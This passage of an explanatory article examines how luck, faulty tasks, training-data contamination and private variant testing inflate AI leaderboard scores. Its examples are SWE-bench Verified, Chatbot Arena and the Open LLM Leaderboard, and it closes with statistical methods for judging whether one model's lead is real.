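| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
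| Tau2-Bench, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.67 | 71.17 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |

The two largest corrections are for the two tests with only 50 tasks. On the airline test, five of the seven models share the top tier, so the results give little evidence about which of them is best. The telecom test is also short, but its leader came first in 94% of the draws and needed little luck to win.

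### Two checks on the correction

Xu and colleagues checked the correction with the random half-splits described in the first section. They calculated it only from the half used for ranking. Subtracting it reduced the top entry's average error across the 14 benchmarks from 2.38 points to 0.73. On SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18.

The method was less accurate elsewhere. On LiveBench's instruction-following test, it left 3.2 of the 7.8 points of error. On the airline test, the leader's score was 4.4 points too high, but the method subtracted 5.9. It also overcorrected the second-placed entry on SWE-bench Verified by 0.7 points.

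The other check used 100 simulated leaderboards with known true scores. Xu and colleagues gave each entry an ability and each task a difficulty, based on the real results. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average before the correction and 0.21 after it. The ordinary bootstrap left an error of 0.46 points.

Shrinkage, which resembles the retest formula, moves each score towards a group average in proportion to its noise. It left 1.10 when the group was all 173 entries. Their scores vary so much that the test looks very reliable, so the method subtracted only about 0.3 points from the winner. But noise matters much more among the few entries competing for first place.

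The correction is much better at removing the average error than at fixing any single score. In the simulation, it reduced the winner's typical error (root mean square) from 1.97 points to 1.55. A corrected score of 78.3% could still easily be a point or two too high or too low.

### Why half the inflation takes four times the tasks

When the leading entries are equally good, the winner's expected inflation is

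inflation = δ / √N

Here δ depends on how many entries are competing for first place and how noisy the differences between them are. As with the standard error, halving the inflation takes four times as many tasks. To keep the inflation below a target ε, a benchmark needs about (δ/ε)² tasks.

For SWE-bench Verified, δ is 1.12 × √500, or about 25 points. Keeping the expected inflation below one point would take about 630 tasks, below half a point about 2,500, and below a quarter of a point about 10,000.

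These figures assume that the leaders are exactly equal in ability and that no new entries arrive. If the leaders differ even slightly, a long enough test separates them and the inflation shrinks faster than the formula predicts. New entries close to the top would increase the inflation.

### What the correction assumes

The method treats the 500 tasks as independent draws, although they come from only 12 projects. An entry that handles one project's code well may score well on many tasks at once. When Xu and colleagues allowed for correlation between results from the same project, the correction for first place hardly changed, at 1.16 points, but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to 4. So the size of the correction is more certain than the number of entries in the top tier.

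Much smaller draws raise the correction for first place from 1.12 points to as much as 1.91. But small draws can also subtract points when luck added almost none. In another simulation, two models with true scores of 50% and 60% attempted 500 tasks. The better one nearly always won, so luck inflated its score by less than 0.01 points. Draws of 268 tasks still subtracted 0.18 points, and even smaller draws subtracted 0.82.

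The correction covers only luck in which tasks were drawn. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) warn that an agent's score can vary a lot between runs, and that a team that reports only its best run overstates what the agent can do. RULER cannot detect this because it has only one set of results per entry. It also cannot detect contamination, because it counts remembered fixes as skill.

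### Faulty tests and remembered fixes

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because of faulty tasks and contamination. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions. One task's tests, for example, fail unless the new code contains a function called `get_annotation`. Other tests checked features that the description did not ask for.

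The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model had trouble with. Even if every other task is sound, 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty. If nobody could pass those tasks without inside information, the highest fair score would be about 84%, only a few points above the leading scores.

Faulty tests lower scores, but they also favor models that remember details of the software. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description did not specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the leaderboard, although the model may have solved some of them without remembering anything.

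OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, adapting its questions over 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some tasks. This shows that the models had seen part of the benchmark in training, but it doesn't show how many points they gained from it.

*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites two earlier findings. Liang and colleagues found that models could name the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks, compared with up to 53% for files from elsewhere. Aleithan and colleagues found that in about a third of successful solutions, the answer was in the task's text or comments. Including the answer makes a task too easy for every entry, whether or not its model saw the task in training.

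According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic checks several SWE-bench versions for signs of memorisation and excludes the flagged tasks from its headline scores.

### Scores on tasks judged clean

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, tried to measure the effect by finding tasks whose fixes the models had probably not seen. Developers usually train on recent copies of public projects, so a model had probably seen a fix if it was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. If later changes had removed the fix by then, they counted the task as clean. This left 174 of the 500 tasks for most of the leading models.

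All ten leading entries in October 2025 did worse on the clean tasks, by 6.4 points on average. The top entry fell from 78.8% to 74.7%. But the clean tasks were also harder. About 15% of them were categorized as taking more than an hour to fix, compared with 9% of the full set. If each entry had kept its usual pass rate at every level of difficulty, the harder mix alone would have lowered scores by 2.9 points on average.

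That leaves about 3.5 points for contamination, but luck could account for much of this too. With so few clean tasks, the gap has a standard error of nearly 3 points, and most of that error is common to all ten entries because they answered nearly the same tasks. The paper's most striking result, a relative fall of more than 20% on tasks that take one to four hours, is based on at most 25 clean tasks.

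The ten entries ranked in the same order on the clean tasks, apart from ties. The effect also seems to be shrinking, as the relative fall was 42.5% for a 2023 model and 5.2% for a 2025 model.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) recommends that leaderboards publish a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. That score would be less affected by contamination but more affected by luck. By the inflation formula, the top score on a 174-task subset would be about 1.9 points too high, compared with 1.1 on the full set.

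### Disguised projects and new tasks

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, kept the tasks but disguised the projects. They reworded the descriptions, renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. All four models they tested did worse:

| Model | Original tasks (%) | Disguised tasks (%) | Change (points) |
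|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | −6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 | −14.4 |

Gemini was tested on only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, which may be why its score fell the most. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the descriptions had little or no effect.

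However, besides hiding memorised answers, the disguise makes it harder to use general knowledge of a project, which is a real skill. A programmer who knows Django, one of the 12 projects, would also work more slowly if someone renamed everything in it. In one Django task, an agent found the same fix with and without the disguise, but needed 217 actions instead of 37. The experiment allowed at most 250 actions per task, so some agents may have failed because they ran out of actions.

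Chen and colleagues tried the disguise on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, to check whether it simply made tasks harder. The model solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise. This supports the view that familiarity had helped it on the older tasks, but the evidence is weak because the model solved only 19 of the new tasks, and losing the same share of its successes as before would have meant solving only four or five fewer.

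GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% of the new tasks. Luck cannot explain a gap of 29.5 points, but harder or faulty tasks could explain much of it. The new tasks came from SWE-rebench, which collects them automatically from thousands of public projects. Engineers checked every task in SWE-bench Verified, but in the original version of SWE-rebench, a language model judged whether each task's tests were fair, and it agreed with human reviewers only 67% of the time.

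### Luck compared with the other causes

| Comparison | Fall in score (points) | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correction for the leaders' luck | 0.9 | |
| Clean tasks, after allowing for difficulty | 1.6 to 5.3 | Luck in which tasks are clean |
| Disguised projects | 6.0 to 14.4 | Loss of legitimate knowledge, limit on actions |
| New tasks, one model | 29.5 | Harder tasks, faulty tests |

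Most of these drops are several times larger than the correction for luck. If the top-ranked model loses ten points on new tasks, luck in its original score probably accounts for about one of them.

Luck matters more for the order of the leading entries. Only two tasks separated first place from third, and chance can easily reverse a lead that small. Contamination and faulty tests affect many entries in similar ways, so they can change scores a lot without changing the order much. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) found this pattern for faulty tests on another coding benchmark, SWE-Milestone. About a quarter of the benchmark's graded milestones had tests that depended on names or file locations missing from the description. Removing those tests changed scores within projects, but the overall ranking held up.

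### The trouble with replacements

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after another audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. By then, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

The best model scored 80.3%, so it passed at least a third of the broken tasks, even if it solved all the sound ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered a detail that the description left out.

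OpenAI now favours tasks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), experts write tasks for code they know well, and incomplete solutions earn partial credit. New tasks reduce the risk of contamination, but the researchers kept those that current leading models did poorly on, so the same models should do slightly better on a second attempt, as with the Apex mathematics problems.

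## Chatbot Arena: publishing the best of many private variants

The correction for luck on SWE-bench Verified requires the results of every entry, so it cannot account for hidden selection, in which a company publishes only the best of several private variants. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. University researchers launched it in May 2023, and its operators later took the name LMArena and then Arena.

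### How votes become ratings

In each Chatbot Arena "battle", a visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names. Visitors keep writing new prompts, so there is no fixed list of questions to leak.

A plain win rate would favor models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength, β, and assumes that

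probability that model i beats model j = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

The site finds the model strengths that make the actual votes most likely, then converts them to a scale like the one used for chess ratings. On the usual chess scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their battles, and one rated 10 points above should win about 51%.

A model's true score here is the rating it would get from an unlimited number of votes. The noise comes from which visitors, prompts and opponents it happened to get. Against evenly matched opponents, the rating's standard error is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and about 6 points after 3,000.

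### Private tests and unequal data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. Arena's public data leave out private tests, so the researchers also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Models sometimes answer this incorrectly, so the counts are approximate.

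*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports 27 private variants from Meta, tested in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Another 16 Meta variants were on a separate leaderboard for questions about images. Academic laboratories had none. The paper's conference version adds that the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

Some models also took part in far more battles than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the highest daily share for a model from Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% between them.

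Extra votes make a rating less noisy, so unequal sampling alone would reduce the role of luck in the large companies' scores. It gives these companies an advantage because they can learn from the extra data. A provider that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt the model receives, and about 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

To estimate what such data are worth, Singh and colleagues trained a small Cohere model on three mixtures of examples. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge:

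| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard (%) | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The gain on ArenaHard is much too large to be luck. Singh and colleagues call it overfitting, but it is closer to specialization, because the test prompts were meant to be separate from the training data and so the improvement carried over to new prompts of the same kind. The model got better at what Arena's visitors ask for, but no better at answering exam questions.

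The site had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based on old prompts while the prompts visitors write change. The share of non-English prompts rose from 24% to 44% in less than two years. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through such a change altered the ranking.

### The best of 27 tries

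Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants and their errors are independent. The highest of 27 draws from a normal curve is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the top scorer's rating should be about two standard errors too high. That is about 13 points if each variant gets 3,000 votes, and 22 points if each gets 1,000. With 3,000 votes per model, a rival's single submission that is actually 10 points better would on average appear 3 points worse.

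Real variants differ in quality, so picking the highest score also tends to pick a better model. Let σ_T be the standard deviation of the variants' true ratings and σ_E the standard error of each measured rating. If both follow normal curves, the best of 27 should lead the average variant by

2.0 × √(σ_T² + σ_E²)

By the retest formula, the share of this lead that is due to luck is

σ_E² / (σ_T² + σ_E²)

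The more the variants differ, the more a company gains by testing them all, and the less of that gain is luck.

Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average rating of 1200 and found that testing 20 of them raised the expected best score by about 50 points. (A summary elsewhere in the paper gives about 100 points for ten variants, which does not match.) The 50-point gain implies that the variants' ratings had a standard deviation of about 27. If each variant had 3,000 votes, only about 3 of the 50 points would be luck, and the rest would reflect real differences in how much voters liked the variants.

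The researchers also ran a test on the real site, submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. That gap is about one standard error of the difference, which is what chance would usually produce. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap is a little over two standard errors, so those versions probably differed in quality.

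### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the charge of favoritism. LMArena says it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and let any provider test as many variants as the system could handle. It says large laboratories test more models because they build more. Counting image models, LMArena had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, so that visitors get better answers.

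Some of the factual dispute is about which models count as open. LMArena objected to a claim that open models had only 8.8% of the leaderboard's data and said the real figure was 40.9%. In the current version of the paper, fully open-source models alone have 8.9%. Adding the 29.7% for models with downloadable weights gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

The operators also objected that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. Their own simulation started from real Arena data and used identical variants. The best of 50 variants, each tested with 3,000 votes, gained about 11 points. The arithmetic above gives about 14 points, but it ignores ties, which would lower the result somewhat. The operators' figure is therefore a fair estimate of the gain from luck, but it leaves out the gain from real differences between variants.

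Chatbot Arena's operators deliberately left real differences between variants out of the simulation. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, they argue that these differences are "not a problem", because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. They say the effect of luck disappears as new votes come in.

The excess disappears slowly if the old votes still count. An 11-point excess from the first 3,000 votes would shrink to about 7 points after 2,000 new votes, and to 1 point after 30,000. Discarding the old votes would remove it at once. Eleven points can also affect a model's rank, because four models scored within the 17 points between Cohere's identical copies.

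LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived, but only if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 18, 2025 it has labeled the score of any model it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model has enough votes from after its release, though the policy does not specify how many. In July 2025 the site began to give less weight to battles between models that meet often, which widened the published margins of error. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* added a public list of retired models and a commitment to release all the votes behind the leaderboard.

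Arena's policy as of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets providers test several variants and learn the results in private. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score and to limit each provider to, for example, three variants at a time, but the policy does neither. Arena also sells evaluations to AI companies, as its *FAQ* explains, so both sides of this dispute have a commercial interest in it.

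### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. The announcement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in *llama 4*, advertised a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that this version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was not the model that people could download.

LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and published more than 2,000 of the entry's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The released version came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind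 in benchmark rankings*. It ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time.

The second test measured a different model, so the drop was not simply regression to the mean, though it looks like it. Luck may have raised the score of 1417 somewhat, since Meta had tested so many variants, but a drop of 30 places is much more than 13 points of luck would usually cause. In Cohere's experiment, a gap of 38 points spanned only nine models.

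Nobody outside Meta and LMArena knows how the other private variants scored, or whether Meta chose the experimental version because of its rating. Measuring the luck in that rating would require new votes on the same experimental version, counted separately from the old ones. If a provider offers a model on the site before its official release, Arena now requires the provider to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical.

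### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

An outsider who doesn't know how many variants a company tested can still ask how many it would take to explain its lead. Yang and Chen (2026) answer this in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* for ordinary benchmarks, where every model attempts the same questions.

On such benchmarks, similar variants share much of their luck. If the errors of 27 equally good variants have a correlation of ρ, the best one's expected excess falls from 2.0 standard errors to

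2.0 × √(1 − ρ)

This is 1.4 standard errors at a correlation of 0.5 and zero at a correlation of 1, because identical models that answer consistently all get the same score. Similarity offers less protection on Chatbot Arena because different voters judge each variant on different prompts. This is why Cohere's two identical copies scored 17 points apart.

Yang and Chen's method takes a published lead over one fixed rival and proceeds as follows:

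1. Assume that the company tested k variants and that none is truly better than the rival. Luck is most likely to produce a large lead if all of them are exactly as good as the rival, so use that case.
2. Assume a minimum correlation, ρ, between the scores of any two variants.
3. Calculate the probability that the best variant would lead by at least the published amount.
4. Find the largest k for which this probability is no more than 5%.

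For step 3, let M be the best variant's lead, measured in standard errors of a single score. Let G be the part of the lead that all the variants share, which includes the rival's own luck. Then

P(M > m) = average over G of [1 − Φ((m − G) / √(1 − ρ))^k]

where Φ gives the area under the normal curve. The term raised to the power k is the probability that all k variants stay below m. This is the earlier formula for at least one success in many attempts, with an allowance for shared luck.

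Repeating the calculation for different values of ρ gives a curve. For example, a lead might survive up to 17 hidden variants if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56. We cannot tell from the curve how many variants the company actually tested.

Without hidden variants, a lead must be at least 1.64 standard errors of the difference to pass this 5% test. With 27 independent variants, the threshold rises to about 2.9. It rises less if the variants are similar. In Yang and Chen's illustrations, 27 similar variants need the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones, or about 2.3 to 2.8.

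The method uses the lowest correlation between any two variants instead of the average. If a company tested 26 near-copies and one very different model, the average correlation would be high, but the different model would still give the company another chance at a lucky score.

### Similar on most questions, less similar on the ranked score

Variants of one model usually agree on most questions, which makes publishing the best one look safer than it is. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319. The typical correlation between two variants was 0.90 with all the questions pooled, but only 0.46 for the average of the two test scores.

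The leaderboard they studied, the Open LLM Leaderboard, ranks models by a simple average of their scores on several tests, so a short test counts as much as a long one. But a short test is noisier. If a test has n questions and the variance per question is v, its contribution to the variance of an average over G tests is

v / (G²n)

GSM8K made up less than 9% of the questions but accounted for about 91% of the noise in the average. The variants' correlation was 0.40 on GSM8K and 0.94 on MMLU. Weighting these correlations by each test's share of the noise gives about 0.45, close to the measured 0.46. Pooling the questions instead gives most of the weight to MMLU, where the variants were much more alike.

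The choice greatly affects the correction. For 27 equally good variants, a correlation of 0.90 implies an excess of about 0.6 standard errors, while 0.46 implies about 1.5.

The lower figure depends on treating each question as a separate random draw. But MMLU covers 57 subjects, and a different version of the test might have covered different ones. When Yang and Chen redrew whole subjects instead of single questions, the correlation on the ranked score rose to 0.92.

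### Leads on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Yang and Chen applied the method to 394 leads between neighboring models from different providers on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The typical lead was 0.17 standard errors. Only three passed the ordinary significance test, which makes no allowance for hidden variants.

A model near the top of the ranking may still be clearly better than one near the bottom, but with 395 models on one list, neighbors are bound to have close scores. Ordinary noise is already enough to explain nearly all one-place leads, so hidden selection rarely changes how we should interpret one.

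The table shows the three leads that passed and two from a later version of the leaderboard. The fourth column uses the Bonferroni correction, a cautious method that works no matter how similar the variants are.

| Leaderboard version and rank | Lead (standard errors) | Supported with no hidden variants | Supported with 27, any similarity | Supported with 27, correlation at least 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
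| First, 1st place | 2.61 | Yes | No | No |
| First, 2nd place | 3.26 | Yes | Yes | Method does not apply |
| First, 3rd place | 1.81 | Yes | No | No |
| Second, 1st place | 2.44 | Yes | No | No |
| Second, 4th place | 3.01 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The method does not apply to the second row because the two competing models were too similar. In the first version, whether the lead for first place survives depends on the number of hidden variants. It would survive 13 to 17 variants at the levels of similarity that Yang and Chen consider. It would survive 27 only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates. Among the comparable families of public models they measured, the highest minimum correlation between pairs in a family was 0.79.

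A "no" in the table is not evidence that anyone tested variants in secret. The figure of 27 comes from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena, and nobody has documented hidden testing on that scale for these entries. The method assumes that the company fixed its list of variants in advance. A company that looks at each score before building the next variant can gain more, as the attack on Kaggle's public scores showed.

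### A statistical artefact that companies can choose to avoid

The excess in a selected score is a statistical artefact in the sense that it does not depend on anyone's motives. A developer who tests 27 equally good variants to find the best one, and reports its score in good faith, gets the same average excess as one who sets out to mislead.

Unlike a student with bad luck on a logic test, a company chooses how many variants to test, which result to publish and whether to mention the others. If it tests several and its rivals test only one model each, it gains an advantage that readers cannot see. LMArena argues that testing variants helps developers find better models. That justifies the private tests, but not using the same votes both to pick the winner and to rate it. The company could end this double-dipping by publishing the number of variants and all their scores, or Arena could end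 it by restarting the vote count when a model goes public.

Arena can restrict a rating to newer votes. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its leaderboards using only votes cast on or after July 1, without giving a reason in its changelog.

New votes would not remove the advantage of a model built to please voters. If visitors like long answers with emoticons, the experimental Maverick could have stayed near the top however many new votes it received.

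## How to read a leaderboard

Readers of a leaderboard can rarely collect new votes or write new tasks, but they can often tell from the published results how far to trust a ranking. The simplest question is whether one model is really better than another.

### Compare two models task by task

Suppose model A solves 390 of 500 tasks and model B solves 380, a lead of two points. Both solve 350 of the tasks and both fail 80. A alone solves 40, and B alone solves 30. Only these last 70 tasks separate the models. If A alone solves b tasks out of n and B alone solves c, the standard error of the lead is

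√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

In this example, the standard error of the lead is 1.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −1.3 to 5.3 points. McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, calculates how often 70 coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 30, which is about 28% of the time. Model A would need to win by at least 44 to 26 to reach significance at the usual 5% level.

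A reader who saw only the two scores would calculate an error bar for each, 1.9 points in both cases, and combine them into a standard error of 2.7 points for the lead. That is too wide, because it counts the luck that the models share. Miller gives the correction, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results across tasks:

standard error of the lead = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

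In the example, ρ is 0.61, which brings the 2.7 points back down to 1.7. Without pairing, the test would need about two and a half times as many tasks to be equally precise. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that this factor was typically 2.15 in 40 comparisons between small public models.

Overlapping error bars don't show that two models are tied. Suppose models A and B attempt the same 500 tasks, and A scores 78% and B 75%. Their separate 95% intervals overlap by more than four points. But if A alone solved 20 of the tasks and B alone solved 5, A's lead is three times its standard error.

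Many leaderboards publish only total scores. For these, readers can use the earlier rule of thumb that models share about half of the noise variance. The standard error of one model's lead over another is then about the same as the standard error of a single score.

### Allow for related questions

Pairing doesn't help if the tasks come in groups and a model's advantage is concentrated in a few of them. The variance of the lead then grows by a factor of about

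1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the average number of tasks per group and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the differences between the two models are within a group. If the 500 tasks came in 50 groups of ten with an ICC of 0.1, the factor would be 1.9 and the standard error would rise from 1.7 points to 2.3.

Even a small correlation among questions in the same group matters when the groups are large. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The fourth-placed model led the fifth by 6.6 points, mostly because of particular subjects. The intraclass correlation was only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject, it raised the variance more than thirtyfold.

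Kotawala calls a lead resolved if the test is long enough to detect a real lead of that size 80% of the time, which requires a lead of about 2.8 standard errors. Four of the nine leads between neighbors were unresolved before the allowance for subjects, and six after it. This standard is demanding, so "unresolved" doesn't mean that a lead is probably luck. The 6.6-point lead was one of the six, but it was still about 2.6 standard errors, enough to pass an ordinary significance test.

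Grouping by subject gives a wider error, which readers need if they want to know how the models would do on other subjects. Those interested only in these 14 subjects can treat them as fixed. With only 14 groups, the size of the wider error is uncertain.

Published error bars often leave all this out. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

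The same formulas can be used to calculate how many questions a test needs. In a worked example, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point lead 80% of the time takes 969 independent questions. For models that disagree as often as A and B do, detecting a two-point lead would take about 2,700 tasks. Kotawala found that four tests from an older leaderboard resolved every lead above five points but no lead of two points or less.

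### Ask which models could be the best

A test comparing two models assumes that the reader chose them before seeing the scores. Leaderboard readers usually choose the top two because of their scores, and a long list gives many chances for a model to lead by luck. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false winner 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the six tests, reduced this to about 4%.

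On real MMLU-Pro results for six small models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before a correction and three after it.

Most readers don't need every pair. They want to know which models could be the best, and a method called multiple comparisons with the best answers that directly. One version works as follows:

1. Redraw the tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keep all the models' results on each task together.
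2. For each model, note how much every rival's lead over it has changed from the real results, and record the largest increase.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and find the increase that only 5% of the draws exceed. This is the model's allowance.
4. Keep every model that trails the leader by no more than its allowance.

The remaining set should contain the truly best model at least 95% of the time. Any rival's lead over that model must be luck, and luck exceeds the allowance in only about 5% of cases.

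The allowance grows with the number of rivals. If every lead has a standard error of 1.7 points, the allowance is about 2.8 points with one rival and about 4.1 points with nine, so a model four points behind the leader on a ten-model leaderboard could still be the best.

*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a 2026 conference paper, applied the method to simulated data based on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Across six tasks, the displayed winner was truly the best model between 0% and 58% of the time. The 95% sets contained between 8 and 35 models.

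These figures are good evidence against reading first place as "the best model", but they don't show that the winner was a bad choice. A winner counts as a failure here whether it is a hundredth of a point worse than the best model or ten points worse. If eight models were almost equal, even a test that detected all but those tiny differences would rank the best one first only about one time in eight.

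Some leaderboards do have a clear winner. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) used a different method to build a set of candidates for the best model, and for one collection of Chatbot Arena ratings, that set contained only one model.

A large set also doesn't mean that its members are equal. A may be too close to B to separate, and B too close to C, while A is clearly better than C. For this reason *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark of systems that continue illustrated stories, refuses to join such near-ties into tiers. (The tiers that Xu and colleagues drew on SWE-bench Verified avoid the problem by requiring all members to share a plausible rank.)

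Checking a ranking repeatedly as results come in adds another source of error. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models and checked their ranking 200 times. Methods designed for a single check at the 5% level produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of the runs. A website that stops testing once the order looks clear will tend to stop when chance has favored the leading model.

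Their remedy imagines a gambler who bets, task by task, that A will outscore B. If A is no better than B, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 5%. The gambler's winnings therefore remain valid evidence that A is better, however often anyone checks them. Khosravi and Huo extend the method to statements about every model's rank, such as whether it belongs in the top three. But the list of models has to be fixed in advance, and most public leaderboards keep adding new ones.

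### Choose a group before correcting the score

Readers can predict the leader's score on new tasks with the retest formula from the first section, which is the simplest form of shrinkage. The formula requires a group average. The obvious group is all the models on the list, but a reader could object that a leading developer's new model doesn't belong with small, old ones.

Suppose the new model scores 80% on a test where the noise has a standard deviation of two points. These invented figures show how the estimate depends on the group:

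| Comparison group | Group average (%) | Standard deviation of true scores (points) | Estimated true score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models on the leaderboard | 60 | 10 | 79.2 |
| Current leading models | 76 | 2 | 78.0 |
| Forecast from the developer's earlier models | 82 | 2 | 81.0 |

The objection to using all models as the group is valid, but shrinking the new model's score toward that group's mean lowers the estimate by less than a point. Shrinkage has little effect in a group this varied, as on SWE-bench Verified. Using the model's real peers lowers the estimate more, because their true scores are close together and luck explains more of the differences among them. Using a forecast based on the developer's own progress raises the estimate, because the model scored below that forecast.

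Each of these estimates depends on a different assumption, made before any testing, about what the model would probably score, and none is the only correct one. It is better to choose the group before seeing the score, because afterwards a reader can easily find a group that gives the result they prefer.

A sensible comparison group can become the wrong one when a model is a real breakthrough. If the model scored 90%, the formula would lower its score to 83% when comparing it with the current leaders. But observed scores in that group should have a standard deviation of only 2.8 points, so a score 14 points above the average is five standard deviations out. With a score that extreme, we should doubt that the model belongs in the group instead of subtracting seven points.

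Forecasting research has the same problem. The classic James–Stein method moves a set of estimates towards their common average, which reduces their total error but can make individual estimates worse. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), about AI systems that predict events, instead moves each forecast towards a center chosen for that question, such as the crowd's forecast. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) moves forecasts towards the average of a cluster of related questions and finds no meaningful gain in accuracy, so related items do not always make a useful group.

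When models belong to one group and their scores are equally noisy, shrinkage also keeps them in the same order but reduces their leads. Reliability among the current leaders in the table is 0.5, so a two-point lead should shrink to about one point on new tasks.

### Ask whether the tasks that chose the system also scored it

A leaderboard score is often for a model with a particular prompt, which the developer may have chosen after trying dozens. If the developer chose the prompt using the same tasks that the published score is based on, the score is subject to the winner's curse. Chatbot Arena's private variants create the same problem on a larger scale.

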